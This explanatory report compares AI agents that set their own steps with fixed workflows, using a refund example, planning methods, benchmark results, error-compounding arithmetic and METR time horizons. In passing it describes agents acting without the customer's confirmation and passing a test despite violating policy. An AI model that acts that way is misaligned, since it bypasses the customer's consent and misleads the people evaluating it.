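# Reliability of AI agents that set their own workflows, and how it would change application development

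## Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides, while the system runs, which step to take next and when to stop. In a fixed workflow, a developer codes the steps and branches beforehand, and a language model carries out some of the steps, such as sorting an incoming message or drafting a reply. Companies build both for customer support, research and programming. An agent can handle cases its developers never thought of, but it is harder to test. Whether developers can give an agent work they would otherwise script depends on its reliability. Reliability here means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average.

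### Models, tool calls and the harness

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It works in tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software turns the instructions into tokens, the model generates new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. The model can do nothing else on its own, so writing "I have refunded your order" does not issue a refund.

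Tool calls are what let it act. The developer gives the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then answer with a structured request, such as a request to look up a certain order number, where it would otherwise have written prose. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. The developer's software reads the request, runs the database query or the refund, and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives the description of the tool and the result, and never the code in between. (Some tools, web search among them, run on the model provider's servers, which spares the developer the work but changes nothing in principle.)

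The software around the model is called the harness. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, a harness builds the prompt, loads memory, selects tools, handles their results, saves messages and decides whether the agent should continue or stop. An agent is therefore always a model plus a harness, and the harness can matter a good deal. When Anthropic's engineers built a programming agent, the model made mistakes with file paths once it had moved out of the project's main folder. The engineers kept the same model but changed the tool to accept only complete paths, and the mistakes stopped.

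### Who picks the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) makes a widely cited distinction between workflows, which run models and tools along predefined code paths, and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It calls both "agentic systems". These terms are not used consistently. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* draws the line in much the same place as Anthropic, and excludes simple chatbots because the model in them does not control what happens next. But it uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, including one that an agent makes up as it goes, so this report calls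 the predefined kind "fixed workflows".

Fixed workflows and agents differ by degree. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* proposes telling them apart by who controls the next action at run time. If a developer could list every branch and stopping condition beforehand, the system is a fixed workflow. This holds even when several models with different roles retry and vote among themselves, which may make the system look like an agent. A system in which a model drafts a plan and software carries it out without deviation is a borderline case, because the model has written a workflow for one task. If the system can revise the plan partway through, it is an agent. Anthropic's own list of workflow patterns includes one that is already some way towards an agent. In "orchestrator-workers", a central model decides what the subtasks are and hands them out to other models.

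Many working systems combine fixed workflows with agents that choose their own steps. A script can handle simple refunds and pass the difficult ones to an agent, or an agent can have a fixed workflow as one of its tools and decide only when to start it. OpenAI's *Agent Builder*, a visual editor that the company now lists among its legacy products, let developers combine agents, tools and control-flow logic in a single diagram.

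### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents in passing as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its context: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model chooses an action. It either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user.
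3. If it has requested a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the run hits a limit such as a maximum number of turns.

A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to that final stop. It can be short or take hundreds of tool calls.

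Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the same thing in symbols. Write *o* for an observation (a user's message, a tool's result) and *a* for an action. At step *t* the context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

and the agent takes its next action according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives each possible action a probability in that context. In an agent of the kind discussed here, the language model is π. Two things follow. The same context can lead to different actions on different occasions, because the model samples its output. And every action depends on all the earlier ones, so a wrong turn at step 3 is part of what the model reads at step 4. The context also cannot grow without limit, since each model has a maximum number of tokens that it can process at once. When a conversation in Codex passes a threshold, according to Bolin, the harness replaces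 the history with a shorter stand-in, and the agent carries on from that.

ReAct was an early and very small version of the loop. Yao and colleagues prompted a Google model to alternate written "thoughts" with one of three actions, which were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. This beat reasoning without tools on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on a set of harder questions (27.4% against 29.4%), where the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In the spring of 2023 two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and had it write and work through its own to-do list. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT for a three-page company website. It delivered one after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, but the privacy policy described the collection of personal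 data, although the reviewer had specified that the company collected none. BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never reached the second. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), most users had given up on both by the end of 2023. Agents that could finish long assignments with some consistency arrived in the second half of 2024. The same article attributes this to developers putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, so that it makes mistakes during training and learns to recover from them. Today's programming agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, still run a loop similar to the one in the 2022 ReAct paper.

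### One refund, built both ways

OpenAI gives refund approval in customer service as an example of a job where fixed rules tend to fall short, because it involves exceptions and judgement. Suppose an online shop wants software to handle requests for refunds on part of an order. The shop lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. This rule comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents.

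As a fixed workflow, the system begins with a sorting step. A language model reads the customer's message and returns one of three labels, and each label leads to a branch:

- *Return.* The model picks out the order number and the items. Code looks up the order. If the parcel has not arrived, or the customer has already used up the one return or exchange, code sends a refusal. Otherwise it states the amount and asks the customer to confirm. On a yes it issues the refund, and on a no it closes the request.
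- *Exchange.* The steps are the same, with a replacement item and a price difference where the refund was.
- *Other.* Code passes the conversation to an employee.

Instead of branches, the agent version has four tools and a one-page policy in ordinary prose. The tools look up an order, list a product's versions and prices, return items, and exchange items. (The retail part of τ-bench has fifteen tools.) The policy sets out the rule about a single return or exchange and requires the agent to state the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The harness puts the policy and the tool descriptions into the context, adds the customer's message, and starts the loop.

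When a customer wants to return only a water bottle, both systems look up the order, offer $54.04, wait for the customer to agree and issue the refund. The agent probably takes longer and costs more, as usually happens when a model chooses the steps, with no benefit to the shop in this case.

A customer in one of the τ-bench tasks wants to return a bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both figures first. The workflow has no branch for this request, but its sorting step still has to return one label. If it returns *exchange*, she saves $41.64, which is $12.40 less than she could have had. If it returns *return*, she gets $54.04, and then the workflow refuses the exchange when she brings it up. She gets the better deal only by luck, because the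 workflow never compared the two sums, and with other prices the same path could have cost her money. The label *other* is the safe outcome, since an employee can work out the request, but then the software has done nothing useful. The developer can add a fourth branch for customers who want both, but then someone will write in about two orders at once. Continuing to add branches leads to the problem OpenAI's guide describes, in which rule sets grow so large that updating them becomes costly and error-prone.

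A successful run of the agent goes differently. The model requests the order and finds the price of the bottle. It then requests the versions of the pet bed and the chair, and adds up what the cheapest ones would save. It tells the customer that the shop allows only one of the two, gives both figures, and asks whether to go ahead with the return. Once she agrees, it calls the return tool once and stops. The model put this sequence together from the policy, the tools and what it found in the order, without a developer planning it.

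The same agent can also make mistakes that the workflow cannot. It might call the return tool after reading only the first half of the message, using up the one permitted change before comparing anything. Or it might do the arithmetic correctly but skip the confirmation.

### What a tester can list

The fixed workflow has seven paths: three through *return* (refused, confirmed, declined), three through *exchange*, and one through *other*. A tester can try all of them. The model in the sorting step can still pick the wrong label or misread an order number, but these errors occur at known places. Their damage is limited because, whatever the model outputs, code checks the order's status and no refund goes out without confirmation.

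There is no such list for the agent. At every step it can call one of four tools or write to the customer, so a run of ten steps can take 5¹⁰ different courses, or nearly ten million, without counting differences in which items it names in a call or how it words a message. Most of these sequences are absurd and a good model will never produce them, but a tester cannot say beforehand which ones it will produce. A run that went well once may go another way the next time, even with the same customer and the same order. Finding the cause of a failure is also harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can trace an error back to a line of code. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses from Anthropic, points out that the programmer of an agent has to reconstruct what was in the context at each step and why the model chose as it did.

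One way around the problem is to check only the final result. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues compare the shop's database after the conversation with the one correct final state, and check that the agent told the customer the figures she asked for. This works only if a task has a single correct outcome. To make sure of that, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for ambiguous instructions. They acknowledge that the method can still miss policy violations. An agent that returns the bottle without asking first leaves the database in the correct state and gets full marks.

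So a passed test shows only that one run of the agent ended well, and the developer has to judge from a number of runs what the next customer will get. Anthropic's advice to businesses follows from this. It recommends fixed workflows where the task is well defined and predictability matters, and it warns those who need the "perfect answer on the first try, 100% of the time" against relying on a single agent. Developers can also take some choices away from the model. If the return tool's code rejects a second return on the same order, none of the ten million sequences can refund that order twice, however the model interprets the policy. The requirement to get a clear yes from the customer is harder to enforce in code, because someone or something has to read her reply and decide whether it was one.

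## How an agent plans, and how its plans compare with fixed ones

The agent loop can run without a plan if the model picks one action at a time, and the resulting sequence is the workflow. A developer can also have the model commit to several actions at once, by asking it for a list of steps, a program or a division of labour, or by supplying a procedure that worked before. These methods differ in how much information the model has when it commits and how easily it can change its actions afterwards.

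| Way of planning | What the model receives | What it produces | When the plan can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | The task and everything that has happened so far | The next action | After every result |
| Plan first | The task and the tool descriptions | A list of steps | Never, after a failure, or after every step, depending on the harness |
| Program as plan | The task, the tool descriptions and sometimes records of earlier runs | Code that calls the tools | When the code fails and the model rewrites it |
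| Sub-agents | A part of the task each, with a fresh context | Reports to the main agent | When the main agent reads the reports |
| Saved procedure | The task and a procedure from a developer or an earlier run | The same steps with new data | When somebody updates the procedure |

### One step at a time, or a plan first

Choosing each action after seeing the last result suits work where nobody can predict what will turn up, but it is shortsighted. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which takes whichever action looks best now without working out where it leads. The shop's agent would be greedy if it returned the water bottle before comparing the savings. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model rereads the growing context at every step. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*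 (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports about ten model calls and 90,000 input tokens per run on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, for requests such as moving an alarm.

A model can write down its steps before acting: look up the order, price the cheapest replacements, compare the savings, ask the customer, make the change. This usually takes fewer model calls, and a person can read the plan before anything happens. But an early assumption can turn out to be false. If the parcel has not arrived yet, for example, the remaining steps make no sense. ReWOO, an early method of this kind, did not show the model any results while carrying out the plan. According to *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), most methods that stick to a plan become fragile when an observation does not fit it.

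The obvious remedy is to let the model rewrite the plan when something goes wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites an experiment in which complete plans with replanning on demand were as accurate as step-by-step work and used a third to half of the tokens. The tasks were well defined and used data tools, so the result may not apply to messier work. Performance also depends on how the harness carries out the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), handing the plan to an ordinary step-by-step loop was often enough for short tasks. On longer tasks, agents did better when the harness kept the plan's structure, for instance by treating goals and sub-goals as separate levels.

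A plan can also be too detailed. In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic had agents build whole applications from a request of a sentence or two, and used a separate planning agent to turn the request into a product specification. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail, because one wrong detail at the start would spread through everything that followed. Without a planner, the building agent started work immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

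### Programs, sub-agents and saved procedures

A model can write its plan as code. In the shop, a few lines can look up the prices, add up both savings and pick the larger without arithmetic errors. García-Carrasco and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which they gave a model records of earlier successful runs and had it answer each new request with a single Python program. The programs solved all 30 test requests, but they cost three times as much as the ordinary agent because every prompt included all the records. Like a fixed workflow, such a program fails on cases its author did not foresee.

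Sub-agents split up the work. Each starts with an empty history, does its part and reports back, which keeps the details out of the main agent's context. But a sub-agent may lack something the main agent knew, or leave something the main agent needed out of its report. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sub-agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an entire program by studying how a working copy behaves. They added components one by one to a minimal harness, and found that sub-agents helped only when their roles fit the task. Three sub-agents with task-specific jobs (analysing the original's behaviour, comparing the two versions, reviewing the result) raised the scores of two strong Chinese models by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Sub-agents with generic roles, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered both scores.

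The last method reuses a procedure. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) distinguishes four ways to supply one: in the agent's standing instructions, from a database, inside the request, or as a single tool. The model reads the procedure and makes each call itself in the first three cases, but in the fourth it makes one call and the tool's code carries out the steps.

García-Carrasco and colleagues went further and had an agent write the workflow. Their "compiler" turns records of successful runs into a graph whose steps either run plain code, ask a model to choose from a list of options, or ask a model for free text. A small engine follows the graph and calls a model only where the graph requires it. On 30 new requests, ten of each of three types, the compiled workflows solved all 30 and the original agent solved 29. The workflows cost about a hundredth as much and took 0.6 seconds rather than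 46. When the compiler had only one record to learn from, however, two of the three workflows fell to 4 and 2 successes out of 10, because it treated the one alarm label and the one direction of change it was given as fixed parts of the procedure. Three records were enough to fix this. But the test requests all followed instructions that the compiler had already processed, with different data, so the result is little evidence of how the workflows would handle new kinds of request.

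### Lost context and early stopping

Two other failures can affect any of these methods in long runs. The first is losing details the agent needs later, because the harness has to shorten the history and nobody knows for certain which details will matter. When Hu and colleagues switched on context compression, the two models read 54% and 77% fewer tokens, but their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because compression had removed requirements and notes on earlier bugs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, which is to keep the complete log outside the context so that the harness can fetch an old event when the model needs it.

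The second is stopping too soon. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. In ProgramBench, one agent examined the original program, a calendar, only three times before it started writing, and its version passed 62% of the tests. With the full harness, it examined the original 45 times and passed 75%. Agents can also spend too long checking. Another agent examined its original program 133 times, ran down its budget and passed 25%. With the full harness, it examined the program 43 times and passed 68%. Hu and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, so the differences are larger than usual.

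### Searching for a workflow automatically

Developers also do not have to design the structure by hand. In 2024 Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS). A "meta agent" writes a workflow as code, software scores it on test tasks, and the meta agent writes the next one, drawing on the best earlier attempts. AFlow, from the same year, represents a workflow as a graph of model calls and looks for a better one with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of variants and spends more attempts on branches that have scored well, while occasionally trying others.

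Much of the 2026 work searches over the whole harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes changes to its own harness based on its failures, and a change is kept only if it does no harm elsewhere. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, in one case from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. *HarnessFlow* (2026) applies tree search to harness designs. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) builds a new arrangement of agents for every request, which makes the search a form of planning at run time. Testing the candidates each time would be impractical, so it uses a learned estimate of their quality instead.

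The result of such a search may suit only one model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which covers agents for software security, a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised a third, weaker model's rate by 24.5 points, but a harness built for that model raised it by 32.2.

The search sometimes produces workflows that its designers didn't intend. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, had a strong model rewrite workflows over several rounds. On eight tasks, the average score rose from 0.55 for workflows written by people to 0.76 for the best learned set, though they report each learned workflow at its best round of evaluation, which inflates its score. For three of the tasks, the rewriting produced ordinary Python programs that didn't use a language model. These programs, sometimes hundreds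 of steps long, extracted the facts from the question and searched for the solution. Most of them also worked on new examples, but they bypassed the tools that the designers had meant the system to use, and the designers wanted workflows that people could understand.

### Writing a workflow from a description

All these searches can try out a candidate or learn from earlier trials, but an office worker who wants a workflow usually has only a description of it. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn such a description into something that runs on Dify or Coze, two platforms where people build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Its 27 tasks come from real business workflows, and each has two to four rounds because the simulated user keeps changing the requirements. For example, the user might first ask for a study plan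 and then for a complete set of tutorials, chapter by chapter.

The benchmark's pass rate is the share of the 79 instructions for which the workflow has a valid format, loads on the platform, uses the right inputs and outputs and makes logical sense. Its resolve rate is the share of 237 test cases in which the workflow also runs and delivers what the user asked for. Of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with a pass rate of 80.2% and a resolve rate of 60.2%. GLM-4.6 had 62.5% and 35.0%, so nearly half of its workflows that passed failed when tested. Most models' results got worse from round to round. Typical errors were broken formatting, connections that the platform does not allow, and steps that used a result before another step had produced it.

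Zhong and colleagues then gave two of the models detailed guidelines, up to five attempts and automatic repair of the most common errors. This added 4.8 and 6.1 points to their resolve rates, so most of the failures remained. The models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the benchmark uses only 20 types of box with simplified settings, while real platforms have hundreds. García-Carrasco's compiler, which had successful runs to copy and a live system to test against, got a perfect score. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that examples and feedback matter a great deal when a model writes a workflow.

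### Free and fixed processes compared

Kumar and colleagues also ran what may be the broadest direct comparison. They built fixed workflows for 19 tasks in finance, medicine, planning and other fields, and gave the same tools and model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to an agent that set its own workflow. The fixed workflows averaged 0.64 correct at $0.70 per hundred tasks, and the agent averaged 0.56 at $1.66. The fixed workflows did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. Their lead was largest on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and tax rules (0.50 against 0.15), but the agent did slightly better on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench (0.56 against 0.52). The comparison somewhat favours the fixed workflows, because the researchers spent about six weeks tuning them by hand and gave the agent a standard prompt.

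Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, got the opposite result with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote flowcharts for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. In one version, the framework LangGraph moved the conversation from box to box, showed the model only the instructions for the current box, and used an extra model call at each junction to choose the branch. In the other, the model had the whole flowchart in its instructions and found its own way through. Over 200 simulated conversations for each version and subject, the failure rates were:

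| Subject | LangGraph | Whole flowchart in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

The second version cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. A Claude model did the scoring and might have been biased toward the freer style, but GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations and also rated the second version higher on task success, accuracy and consistency. The experiment used no tools or real customers. In its fixed version, a model with a narrow view made the routing decisions, and routing errors caused many of the failures. A workflow that routes by checking an order's status in code does not have this weakness.

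Other comparisons favor either fixed workflows or agents, depending mostly on how predictable the work is. On a single healthcare portal with a stable interface, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) found conventional automation as reliable as an agent and cheaper, at $0.03 per report against $0.19. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested repairing broken research code, where each error message determines what to do next. A fixed sequence of prompts succeeded in 52.9% of the simplest cases, and the same model in two agent harnesses did better by 28.6 and 43.4 percentage points.

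### How much the harness matters

An agent in a tight harness falls between a fixed workflow and a free agent. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, August 2026) tested whether tight constraints make an agent repeat itself exactly. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, each calculated expected losses on 12 loans and classified ten contract clauses. The harness fixed the order of four stages, allowed one tool in each, checked every result and limited retries. Dhage ran each combination of task and model 100 times and counted how many runs matched the most common record exactly.

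The share of identical runs rose significantly in one combination (from 42% to 55%), fell significantly in two (from 79% to 68% and from 56% to 38%), and hardly changed in the fourth. This was because the models wrote a short plan before starting and the harness let them word it freely, so one run had "load_document" where another had "Load Document". The tool calls, stages and final answers were already almost the same every time. Dhage then required the plan to be a structured list and had software check it against the permitted stages before the first tool call. With this change, the share of identical runs reached 100% in three combinations and 98% in the fourth (the abstract gives 100% for all four).

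Part of this improvement follows from the method, because the harness now recorded the standardised plan instead of the model's own words. At least 97% of answers had been correct all along, so the study mainly shows that a measure of repeatability can pick up differences that do not matter, and that each layer of a run has to be examined separately. Both tasks had only one right path, so the study offers little evidence about tasks where the path is not fixed. With the checks, Qwen ran 14% to 25% faster than with no harness, while Gemma ran 41% to 47% slower.

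Changing the harness can have a much larger effect when a strong model does open-ended work. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data of a published paper, and the agent must install everything, run it and answer questions about the results. Researchers at Princeton University first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent, where it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it scored 78%. The Princeton team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, in December 2025, that a manual check had found grading errors in nine tasks. The team marked eight of the answers as correct and dropped one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%.

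The change of harness therefore accounts for 36 points and the corrected grading for another 17. The 42% and 95% scores are not comparable, because the 42% still rests on the old grading. The better result also cost less, at $87 against more than $150 on Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, though each figure comes from a single run.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Both harnesses run an agent, so the comparison did not test free plans against fixed ones. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% against 51% in CORE-Agent. The Princeton team suggests that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Either way, a model's performance in one harness is a poor guide to its performance in another. *The Harness Is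 the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for compliance with banking rules. One model was the most compliant of four when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to find the policy by searching, although the differences between models ranked next to each other were within the margin of error.

### Whether hand-built structure becomes a burden

The second guess is part of a larger argument. Developers add structure to a harness because the model cannot do something reliably on its own. Once a newer model can, the structure still adds time and expense and may do harm. Anthropic's engineers kept Sonnet 4.5 from stopping early by periodically clearing its context and restarting it with written notes. Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets became "dead weight". The engineers had also made the agent build one feature at a time, but they dropped this requirement with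 Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for more than two hours without it. Dennis and colleagues conclude more generally that, for well-defined procedures, "the models may have outgrown the scaffolding".

Hu and colleagues' measurements support this only in part. On a standard test of bug fixing, the elaborate harness OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the latest models consistently gained from a complex harness, presumably because the weaker ones could not use it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that some harness will remain necessary whenever a task is longer than the context window. The Anthropic engineer who built the applications kept the planner and a separate checking agent, and expects the tasks that benefit from such structure to become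 harder as models improve.

Some structure exists so that people can check the process, not to make up for a weak model. A bank's auditor may need to know that every loan went through the same steps, whether or not the answers were right. A reviewer can see from García-Carrasco's compiled graph, before the first run, which operations the system can perform and which choices it leaves to a model. An agent that invents its steps can't offer this, however good it is. The argument about outgrown scaffolding doesn't apply to this kind of structure, but developers who remove parts of a harness because the success rate stays the same could easily remove it by mistake.

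Cost is the other reason to keep a fixed process, and here the answer depends on repetition. If it costs *C* to collect the example runs and compile a workflow, and each run costs *a* with the agent and *r* with the workflow, compiling pays off after

*n* = *C* / (*a* − *r*)

runs. For one type of request, deleting songs by year, *C* was $0.126, *a* was $0.0041 and *r* was zero, which gives 31 runs. The other two types needed 41 and 50. This leaves out the time of anyone who reviews the workflow or repairs it when an app changes, so the real threshold is higher, but a company that handles the same request every day would soon pass it. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes an organisation that works this way. Agents investigate incidents, and once a pattern has recurred often enough and passed its tests, a fixed workflow takes over. Over eight months costs fell by more than 70% while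 the volume of work doubled, although this was one organisation and not a controlled comparison. Incidents of a new kind still go to an agent, and a workflow that stops working goes back to one.

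## Why success falls as tasks get longer

García-Carrasco's compiler produced workflows with few steps, and a tester could check each step. An agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any one of them can ruin the result. How fast the risk grows depends on how often the agent repairs its mistakes and whether one mistake leads to others.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake fails the task. The probability of success is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

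By the same arithmetic, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can manage. At 99% per step, success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.5% this takes 138 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests made up of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. On a one-step test, going from 99% to 99.5% raises the score by only half a percentage point.

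Agents also notice some of their mistakes and put them right. If a step fails with probability *e*, and the agent repairs the failure with probability *r*, the chance that a step does lasting damage is *e*(1 − *r*), and the chance of completing the task is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.01, *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the agent completes about 90% of tasks, up from under 40%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. If it repairs only half its mistakes, the figure drops to 61%. To complete 99% of these tasks, it would have to repair about 99% of its mistakes.

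Both formulas ignore differences in difficulty between steps. If the agent gets one step right half the time and the rest are trivial, its success rate is about 50% however many steps there are. The formulas also ignore that the number of steps varies, because the agent chooses them, and that every repair uses up some of its budget and context.

The largest simplification is probably the single value for *r*. If the shop's agent mistypes an order number, the lookup tool reports an error and the agent tries again. If it returns the water bottle too early, it cannot undo the return, so *r* for that step is zero. An agent also cannot repair a mistake it has no sign of. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model and a newer model in its first paper on long tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues,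 2025). The newer model adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one had often repeated an action that did not work. But agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information they had not been given.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The steps are not independent either, because the model reads its earlier steps before it takes the next one. To isolate this effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the complete plan for a task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when the task got longer, although each step was simple. The length of the context was only part of the reason. A model was also more likely to make a mistake when the context contained its own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that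 wrote out their reasoning before answering were less affected, and could also carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the agent with a 1% error rate still repairs 90% of its mistakes, but its first mistake, repaired or not, triples its error rate for the rest of the run. This lowers its success rate from 90% to 85% over 100 steps, which a developer might not notice in testing, and from 37% to 6% over 1,000 steps. Self-conditioning is also a reason to restart a long run with a fresh context now and then, as Anthropic's engineers did for a different reason, because the restart removes the old mistakes from view.

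A newer set of experiments suggests that longer tasks lower accuracy even without earlier mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models two versions of the same problem, one with twice as many steps as the other, and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The shared steps came first, so mistakes in the extra steps could not have affected them. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. The longer version's prompt also had longer lists for the model to look things up in, which accounted for the largest part of the drop in one model and about half in the other. The task was artificial, but Zhao cites a similar finding from another group, that combining unrelated sub-tasks into one request made a model less accurate on each of them.

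So a model's *p* can fall as the task gets longer, and again after a mistake. Forecasts for long tasks based on success rates from short ones are therefore likely to be too high.

### Measuring length in human time

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, since one agent may need 20 steps where another needs 200. METR instead uses the time a human expert would take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same estimate for an 80% success rate.

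METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Then it runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls, the curve is

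*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The curve is based on the assumption that doubling the time a task takes a human divides the agent's odds of success by the same factor, 2^β, whether that time goes from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human testers came to each task without background knowledge, so the two hours reflect the time a new employee or freelancer would need, not somebody who knows the project. For long tasks, METR wants work that nobody could easily divide up, such as tracking down a bug where each repair uncovers another problem. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, although *p*ⁿ would fit that case best.

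### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's first results. If a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have proportionally more steps, then the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human time. Its success rate is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

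which is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon *h* is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

In this model, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about one seventieth of it. Ord also used the model to estimate that if horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length six or seven months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it two years after the 50% horizon.

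In METR's data, success drops to 80% on shorter tasks than the half-life model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts a factor of about three. For GPT-5, METR reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The model predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

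The gap may be wider for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. One unconfirmed figure puts the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range would predict an 80% horizon of 1 hour 42 minutes.

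GPT-5's two horizons are enough to draw both curves:

| Length of task in human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

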